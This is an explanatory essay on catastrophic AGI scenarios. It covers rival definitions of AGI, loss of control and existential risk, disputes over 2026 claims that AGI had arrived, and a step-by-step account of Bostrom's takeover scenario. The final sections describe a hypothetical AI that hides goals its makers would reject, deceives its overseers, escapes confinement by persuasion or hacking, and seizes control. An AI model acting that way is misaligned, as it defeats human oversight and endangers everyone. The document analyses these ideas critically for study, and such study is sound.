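# Catastrophic AGI scenarios and the disagreement over what artificial general intelligence would be

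## What are AGI, superintelligence and a threat pathway?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least about as well as people. Cognitive tasks, such as writing, programming or planning, consist of handling information. Since the 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have described how AGI could lead to human extinction or to people permanently losing control of their future. These descriptions range from paragraph-long thought experiments to arguments that fill much of a book. All of them assume something about what kind of machine AGI would be, which researchers have never agreed on.

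### The machine

Definitions of AGI usually compare a machine with people, but they differ over which people and how many tasks. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), require a system to equal or exceed human intelligence in "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), require it to do so in "all or almost all" of them. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compare machines with a well-educated adult and score them from 0% to 100% on tests like those psychologists give people. A program that writes excellent software but cannot retain what it learned last week might meet the first definition and fail the other two. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human intelligence as the standard altogether, arguing that human cognition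 is not meaningfully general.

Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly all fields that matter, which is a higher bar than AGI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, quotes an early version of Bostrom's definition, which compares the machine with "the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build it, so either a single program or a large network of cooperating programs could qualify. Many scenarios begin with AGI but need superintelligence for the disaster itself, so they also need an account of the transition from AGI to superintelligence, known as takeoff.

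An agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome. A chess program is an agent in a limited sense, since it picks moves that lead towards a win, whereas a program that translates a letter on request and then stops is hardly an agent. People have long disagreed about whether AGI has to be an agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which makes agency part of intelligence. The engineer Eric Drexler holds that a growing body of AI tools, increasingly used to develop further AI, could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agents. Everitt and colleagues report both views, along with the worry that people would turn tools into agents anyway because agents are more useful.

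Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, always with the coin in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate the game, but it had learned the wrong goal.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismiss the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. They argue that a powerful AI could be catastrophic because it is indifferent to people, not because it hates them. People need scarce resources to live, and the AI might have other uses for those resources. This argument usually rests on two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final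 goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

### Extinction and loss of control

A global catastrophe does grave damage across the world. An existential catastrophe is worse because humankind cannot recover from it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a danger threatens a person, a locality or all of humankind. Intensity is whether the harm is "endurable", meaning the victims can recover from it or learn to cope with it, or "terminal", meaning it destroys them or cripples them irreversibly. A world war with conventional weapons would be global but endurable, as would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, however horrible. A danger that is both global and terminal is existential, meaning it would "annihilate Earth-originating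 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Permanence matters more here than the number of dead. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought most people would see the larger gap between peace and the first war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because the second also removes everyone who would have lived later. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes the passage and estimates how many future lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, that makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. This estimate explains why these writers give so much attention to events that they cannot show to be likely. Bostrom says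 openly that the argument assumes the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Someone who rejects this moral premise still has reason to worry about the people now alive, but the number of future lives no longer makes the stakes astronomically larger.

Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. In the 2012 paper Bostrom lists four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation that is irreparably flawed, and a good one that later goes to ruin. Much of the writing on AI concerns outcomes that people survive, usually called disempowerment, meaning that humans lose the ability to steer their future, whether suddenly or gradually.

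Burden and colleagues describe a gradual scenario proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Companies and governments hand AI systems more and more work, including policing and logistics. Developers have trained these systems on measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. As the systems become more capable, their objectives shape more of the world. No single day marks the point of no return, but people eventually lose most of their control, even if they don't die out.

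Extinction requires much more than disempowerment, and treating them as one outcome hides this difference. To cause extinction, something has to kill everyone, including people on remote islands and people who have prepared for disaster, or make the planet unlivable for all of them. Disempowerment requires only that people cannot take back the important decisions. An argument strong enough to establish disempowerment may therefore fall well short of establishing extinction. Extinction also does not require a machine to take control. Bostrom's 2002 list includes an engineered virus released by a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic", and an AI that only helped design the virus would be a tool in a human crime.

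"Loss of control", the phrase that governments and companies now prefer, covers an even wider range of outcomes. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Because control could sometimes be regained, a loss of control in this sense need not be an existential catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even where recovery is impossible, the result could be a lasting dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity rather than extinction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines the term much more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could happen with a single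 program on one company's servers.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of "loss of control" in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which grades cases by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to stop. A "bounded" loss of control does severe harm that people can still interrupt, while a "strict" one does severe harm that persists. Of these, only strict loss of control comes close to what Bostrom means by "existential".

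Loss of control can also happen in two ways. People may passively cede control, perhaps agreeing to every step, or AI systems may actively undermine it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases and allows for one system or many. Takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans, is an example of the active case.

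### The line of writers

Most later writers start from an argument published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Suppose a machine could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. In the passage Burden and colleagues quote, Good concludes that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it, and much of the later literature is about that condition.

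Good had tried out the idea three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), supposing that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one equal to the baby Newton a small percentage more. One could then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a better one. Good's guess for the date was 1978. If several such machines communicated closely enough, Good wrote, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several, a question that still divides the field. Good hoped there would eventually be a single machine, under the United Nations, for fear that separate machines would come into conflict.

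For decades few people took this up. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good at length in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and named the physical extinction of the human race as a possible result. Through the 1990s and 2000s, interest came mainly from futurists, online communities and a small number of researchers who wanted to build general AI when most of their colleagues worked on narrow problems. The first conference on artificial general intelligence took place in 2008. In a survey of 21 attendees at the next one, in 2009, the median date given for superhuman AGI was 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe".

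Yudkowsky came from this world. The institute Yudkowsky founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first meant to build a safe superintelligence and later turned to the dangers of anyone building one. Bostrom was a philosopher interested in all the ways humanity might end. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability and puts a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, a nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and brought the argument to a general audience.

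The wider public debate dates from about 2023. In November of that year, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The summit led to a series of reports chaired by Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. California has since passed a law that lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether human extinction is plausible. Those who find it implausible either think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

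### Scenarios and threat pathways

Most of these writers make their case with scenarios. A scenario is a story of one way events could unfold, with actors and an order of steps. A threat pathway is a chain of causes from a property of an AI system to a stated harm, with each link named. The two are easy to confuse because a good scenario usually contains a pathway.

When a pan of oil is heating on a kitchen stove, the hot oil is the hazard, something that can do harm but has not yet done any. The event is the oil catching fire, and the consequence is a burnt kitchen and perhaps an injured cook. In one possible scenario, the cook puts the pan on at six, spends a quarter of an hour on the telephone in the hall, and the flames reach the curtains. The pathway is the sequence of causes without those details. An unattended burner heats the oil until it ignites, the flame reaches something else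 that burns, and the fire spreads before anyone can put it out.

A pathway can hold even if every detail of the scenario is wrong. The fire could have started the same way if the doorbell had rung instead of the telephone. A realistic scenario can also depend on a pathway that fails. If the stove has a cut-out that switches off an overheated burner, the fire never starts. Investigators can also test the links of a pathway one at a time. A laboratory can measure the temperature at which the oil ignites without burning down a house, and a manufacturer who knows the links knows where to intervene.

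According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control over AI would require three things: systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity in those systems to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. These conditions outline a threat pathway but leave out most of its steps. Bengio and colleagues also count a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence, though several researchers have drawn up their own pathway models.

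Someone investigating a kitchen fire can examine the stove and draw on records of how similar parts behaved in other fires. Writers on AGI have had nothing comparable. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, a good guess at the direction AI has taken. He declined to guess how later machines would work because machines would design them, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" More than fifty years later, Everitt and colleagues wrote that researchers could still "only guess" at the technology, algorithms and structure of AGI, and that even a blueprint might not make its behaviour easy to predict.

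Researchers are better placed now than they were then, because they can run experiments on general-purpose systems. But developers of these systems cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce, and it remains open whether AGI would be one agent, a set of tools or a population of systems. It is therefore unclear how far anyone can trace the ways AGI might fail, as an engineer can for a known machine.

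## What do researchers disagree about when they disagree about AGI?

Arguments about AGI often mix two disputes. The first is about the threshold, or how capable a machine must be, and at how many things, to count as AGI. The second is about form, or what sort of thing that machine would be. People who agree on the threshold can still imagine very different machines. If two people accept that AGI has arrived once AI can do most office work, one may picture a single program with plans of its own, while the other pictures ten thousand separate programs, each doing what a clerk tells it. Only the single program with its own plans is much like the machine in the best-known catastrophe scenarios.

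### Where the threshold lies

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in "complexity and speed". Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. That book described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve many kinds of problem. Most later definitions still require the ability to solve many kinds of problem, but not self-control.

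Legg's definition with Marcus Hutter, which makes intelligence an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments, also has a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that produces rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to receive there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is its expected reward summed over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula can rank agents, but it makes no reference to human beings and does not define a score at which an agent would count as AGI.

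OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). Mustafa Suleyman has proposed a similar test, in which a program has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Critics object that such definitions treat unpaid work as worth less. These definitions also set a threshold that is hard to check in a laboratory, since a high score on an accountancy test is weak evidence that a firm could do without its accountants.

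The AI researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure of intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that benchmark scores measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns skills on tasks it has not met before. The ARC-AGI tests apply this definition, using puzzles that people find easy and that a program cannot prepare for by memorising. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026).

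Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, scores depth of performance separately from generality. It placed the leading language models of the time at the lowest AGI level, "Emerging AGI", and described the next level, "Competent AGI", as the closest to what most people had meant by the term. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, replaced these levels with a profile of ten faculties, among them perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they propose giving the same tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the share of people the machine outperforms. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical so far, because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including attention and learning.

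### One score or ten

*A Definition of AGI* goes further than the DeepMind framework by giving actual models a total score. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests and makes each worth ten points, with a score of 100 meaning AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
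| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total put it more than halfway to AGI even though it scored zero, as GPT-4 had, for storing new long-term memories. Full marks in mathematics made up for the zero. Averaging always allows a high score to offset a low one. A machine that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has the same average as a machine that scores 50 on both, but it will fail at almost any job that needs both abilities.

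Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of stricter averages:

AGI<sub>p</sub> = ( (1/n) Σ s<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup> )<sup>1/p</sup>

Each s<sub>i</sub> is the score on one of n abilities, and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which falls close to the lowest score. The uneven machine above gets 50, 30 and 18 on these three averages, while the even one gets 50 each time. Fourati's final measure is the mean of the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (Fourati's figure for its ordinary average) to 24%.

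The new numbers also depend on a choice, in this case how to treat zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth and gets 16% for GPT-5. Using a thousandth would roughly double that. The 24% is therefore no truer a measure of the distance to AGI than the 57% was. The drop from 57% to 24% is more informative, because a machine with even abilities would score about the same on both measures. Fourati also calculates that raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% would add only three points to the plain average but would raise the stricter measure substantially. In catastrophic scenarios, the missing ability may matter more than the total, because a machine that cannot store new memories would struggle to carry out a plan lasting months unless its builders gave it an external memory.

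Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others, rather than a long list of abilities. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 60% in people. On a set of four benchmarks, the share peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when developers began to build models specialised in reasoning. The last group contains only four models, so the fall may be due to chance. If it is real, language models became less general, in the psychologists' sense, as they became more capable.

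### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. Huang had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was here. R&D World reports that in that remark he defined AGI as an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

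Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition in September. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs the field's research conference, therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The most striking results come from ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in Chollet's series, in which a player has to work out the goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. Yet ARC Prize, which runs the test, had warned that a perfect score would not in itself prove AGI.

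Other comparisons were harder to make. For some older tests, including Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. OpenAI had also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, within days of the claims. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof and that the company then used Astra to formalise and check it. The society is right to be cautious here, because one system may not be able to do alone what several can do together.

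The researchers who replied mostly accepted the results but disagreed about what they showed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thought the announcement came years late. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. On this view, generality is separate from level of intelligence, so the first large language models were general even though they were not very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Predicting the next word in any text takes so much knowledge of the world that a model trained to do it can attempt almost any task a user describes. Agüera y Arcas had made this case with Peter Norvig in 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and a co-author immediately disputed it in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replying that by the classical criteria language models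 "hardly qualify".

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, applied a standard much like Chollet's. Bach argued that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, though faster. *A Definition of AGI* gives machines points for speed, but Astra's speed did little to persuade Goertzel.

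Marcus objected both to Huang's claim and to the way he had made it, writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". In a bet at the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. After Astra's release, Marcus wrote in remarks reproduced in a physics forum discussion, *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten. He had made his underlying complaint before Astra, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse those who announce AGI of confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

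The consultancy Forrester identified a weakness in Marcus's position. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which asks only for the abilities of a well-educated adult, but several of the tasks in the bet look closer to superintelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. Forrester's own criteria, published in August 2025, require a system to learn for itself, build its own tools and collaborate. Astra wrote new software libraries during a game and learned as it played, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Forrester counted this as a bare pass. A reader who thinks an AGI should retain what it learns between sessions could fail Astra on the same evidence.

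### Contested, mythical or merely vague

Aguilera Briones argues that better measurement will not settle the disagreement, because the rival tests measure different quantities. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who called certain concepts in politics, art and morality "essentially contested". Competent people go on disagreeing about how to apply such a concept because it combines a description with a judgement of worth. "Intelligent" seems to work this way, since calling a machine intelligent both describes and praises it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar point about what definitions of AGI include. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks, while a test suggested by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. No experiment can show which is correct, because the choice depends on whether one values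 manual skill as a part of intelligence.

To show how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family that measures task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so Astra might change some of the verdicts. The paper also does not make the full philosophical claim. Gallie required the disputing parties to recognise a common example of what they are arguing about, and Aguilera Briones does not try to show that they do.

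The events of September 2026 fit the prediction that new evidence will not end the argument. Leading models had scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before Astra, and Astra's much higher score did not change most participants' positions. But people can dispute the threshold only while machines fall between the lowest and highest bars anyone has proposed. There would be very little left to dispute about a machine that passed all the tests, including making coffee, and did every job.

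The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) think the term AGI does not deserve such careful definition. In *The Myth of AGI*, they call it "a vague signifier" that attracts money and helps technology companies avoid accountability. They note that definitions tend to suit whoever offers them. For example, a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. They also argue that promises and fears about AGI distract from present social problems and help justify limits on regulation.

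Much of this is a fair account of how companies use the word, and Huang's declaration is a good example. But even if companies have every reason to exaggerate what their machines can do, we still have to test the machines to find out. The essay also describes chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That description looks much weaker after Astra, whose results range from mathematics to operating a computer.

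A vague term can still be useful when the thing it names is far away. Someone leaving Paris can head for "the Alps" even though no one can say exactly where the Alps begin. By this reasoning, "AGI" worked well as a term when AGI was distant, and the disputes of 2026 are to be expected as it gets closer. But the comparison only accounts for disagreement about the threshold. A traveller to the Alps at least knows to expect mountains, while researchers also disagree about what kind of thing AGI would be.

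### What form the system would take

Catastrophe scenarios depend on five features of the machine, and a definition of AGI may settle any of them or none.

Agency is a matter of degree, and a machine would need a good deal of it to seize power. It would have to be able to plan and also be inclined to act on its plans. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will tend to do, which they call its propensities, and they leave propensities out of their framework.

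Unity concerns whether AGI would be one system with one set of goals, or many systems whose goals might differ. Drexler's collection of AI services would have very little unity. It is hard to say where one system ends even in products now on sale. For example, Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model with different software around it. Burnell and colleagues would assess a system as a whole, including its tools, but they concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

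Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Outwitting every government on Earth would take more breadth than designing a virus. Speed of arrival is how quickly AI goes from being easy for people to manage to far exceeding them. This might take days or decades, and it determines how long people have to notice a problem and respond.

The fifth feature is access to the physical world. A machine might have robots, laboratories or weapons, or it might have only a text window and whatever people agree to do for it. Access is different from physical skill. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills to measure the mind alone, so a system could score 100% without being able to pick up a cup. That system might still run a factory through other machines, or through employees who follow its emailed instructions.

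| Definition | Agency | One or many | Breadth | Speed of arrival | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Required | Open | A wide range of environments | Open | Open |
| OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous" | Open | Most economically valuable work | Open | Open |
| Chollet | Open | Open | Unfamiliar tasks | Open | Open |
| *Levels of AGI* | Open | Open | Graded by level | Open | Open |
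| Burnell and colleagues | Planning only | Open | Ten faculties | Open | Open |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Planning only | Open | Ten abilities | Open | Open |

All six definitions specify breadth in some way. Two also require agency or something close to it, and two more test whether a system can plan, but not whether it would pursue plans of its own. None specifies the other three features. This is reasonable for definitions meant to measure progress, which should not assume how a system is designed. But AGI could arrive under any of these definitions, and we would still know little about which catastrophe scenario, if any, had become more likely.

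### Three views of AI

Policymakers cannot leave the form of AI open in the same way, because a law has to specify what it covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026), based on workshops that more than 300 people attended, sorts the policy debate into three camps but notes that many people hold views from more than one.

The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped. Its members see the real actors as the investors, companies and officials who project extraordinary powers onto a limited technology, much as enthusiasts did with cryptocurrencies. They worry about fraud, a financial bubble and governments buying systems that don't work. They also expect AI's present limitations to persist, though Astra's results four months later count against that expectation. Their financial warnings don't depend on those limitations persisting, because investors can overpay for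 a technology that works.

The "normal technology" camp takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity or steam power, and reject the habit of treating it as "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". A normal technology can still have large effects. Electricity transformed industry, but productivity rose only after firms had reorganised their factories around it, and the camp expects AI to spread over decades in a similar way. It also argues that current systems are better as partners for people than as replacements, because they can do a task once and then fail at a closely related one. It sees the dangers in how people use AI, whether by trusting it too much, building it into critical services before it is reliable, or using it to carry out attacks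 that were once beyond their skill. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does little to refute this camp, because the camp's central claim is about how quickly institutions change.

The "autonomous power" camp thinks current systems may lead within years to machines that are far more capable than people and could act independently. It cites rapid progress in software engineering, which could speed up AI research itself, and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power and resources. Some of the most ambitious hopes for AI also come from this camp, because a machine able to escape human control could presumably also cure many diseases.

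The Federation of American Scientists gives six reasons why the camps diverge, and three of them overlap with the features of form. The camps disagree about agency, meaning whether an AI can be an actor. Fears of losing control look overdrawn if it cannot, and rules designed to stop people misusing AI look incomplete if it can. The camps also disagree about the pace of change and about what they are studying. One person has a model's test scores in mind and another has a failed government contract, so both may be right about different things.

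The other three reasons concern how people think about a technology with an unknown future. First, the camps compare it to different things, so someone who compares it to cryptocurrency will expect a very different future from someone who compares it to the evolution of a new species. Second, some use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, others defending against human attackers, and others controlling a machine with goals of its own. Finally, the camps disagree about evidence. Some analysts give most weight to trends in test scores, and others to failed deployments and slow adoption. Many who fear autonomous AI rely on extrapolation and thought experiments because they think the worst risks could occur before anyone had direct evidence of them.

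## What happens, step by step, in Bostrom's takeover scenario?

The best-known story of an AI takeover comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, and it is more specific about the form of the machine than most definitions of AGI are. A single system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities, hides its aims for as long as people could stop it, and then takes control of the world. Bostrom asks in chapter 5 whether the first superintelligence could get far enough ahead to take over, tells the story in four phases in chapter 6, and argues in chapter 8 that the result would probably be disastrous.

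### The paperclip example

Bostrom described an ending for this scenario more than ten years before the book, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The team that designed the goal meant well but made a mistake. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) explains that Bostrom wanted to stop people from picturing such a machine as an especially clever human.

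Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine would keep a silly goal, because an agent judges its options by the goals it has now. A machine that wants to make paperclips has a reason not to turn itself into one that wants to write poetry, since the world would then contain fewer paperclips. Bostrom restricts this argument to minds with one clearly identified top goal, and adds that people may not have one.

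In the 2003 paper, Bostrom allows that a specialised superintelligence might be just a tool, but holds that a general one could make its own plans and is better thought of as an autonomous agent. However, a system that can plan anything a user asks for need not have plans of its own, and Bostrom gives no separate argument that it would. He writes that a superintelligence "could kill off all other agents", persuade them or block them, but gives no sequence of events by which it would get into a position to do so.

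### Six superpowers

Bostrom's book starts with the abilities a system would need to take over. *Superintelligence 8*, researcher Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group, lists the six that Bostrom calls "superpowers".

| Superpower | What it would let a system do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
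| Social manipulation | Win support, steer people's decisions, talk its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Steal computing power and money, or escape confinement by technical means |
| Technology research | Create military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earn the money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom says a system has a superpower in an area only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. To have a hacking superpower, for example, it would have to beat all the world's hackers and security teams together, along with whatever AI they were using. The threshold therefore rises as other people's AI improves, and a test that compares a model with individual experts cannot show that the model meets it.

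A system would not need all six at the start. One that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked, so intelligence amplification comes first in the scenario.

### The four phases

In the first phase, pre-criticality, a research team develops a "seed AI", an early system that can help improve its own design. The programmers do most of the work at first, but the system gradually takes over until it contributes more to its own improvement than they do. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. The scenario stops here if the seed AI stops improving before the crossover, or if the team sees something alarming and shuts the project down.

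Recursive self-improvement begins at the crossover and sets off the intelligence explosion that Good described. Bostrom expresses the system's rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. By the end of the explosion, the system is "strongly superintelligent" and may have acquired all the superpowers it lacked.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, an early review of the book, Brundage (2015) collects three doubts about this phase. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. If so, there is no single thing to improve, and one project could not plausibly outrun the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology, a rough measure of effort, strongly affects how fast it improves. Bengio thought that AI research might one day be blocked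 by exponentially growing complexity, which could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having larger brains than people.

Bengio's wall would prevent an intelligence explosion everywhere. If Hanson is right, AI could still improve very quickly, but the gains would be spread across many projects and no single system would get far ahead of the others. The later phases of Bostrom's scenario require a system with such a lead, so Hanson's objection is as serious for the scenario as Bengio's.

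In the third phase, covert preparation, the new superintelligence has goals that its makers would not accept, and it knows they could still switch it off. It works out a robust long-term plan, behaves as they hope it will, and escapes from confinement if it has to. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that even a machine on an isolated computer, with only a text window, might persuade its handlers to release it. The "preliminary experimental evidence" he cited was an exercise in which Yudkowsky played the AI, so it showed at most that one person can persuade another. If this phase succeeds, the AI has a plan and the means to carry it out, and nobody has noticed. The phase fails if people catch the deception, or if the AI overestimates its strength and moves too early. An AI that has only just become clever enough to see why it should deceive people might also do it badly.

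Overt implementation begins when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It carries out its plan, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove any opposition. People could also die as a side effect, for example if the AI covered the planet in paperclip factories. At the end of the phase, the AI runs the world. This phase depends heavily on technology that doesn't yet exist. Bostrom's 2003 list of what a superintelligence might invent includes weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power.

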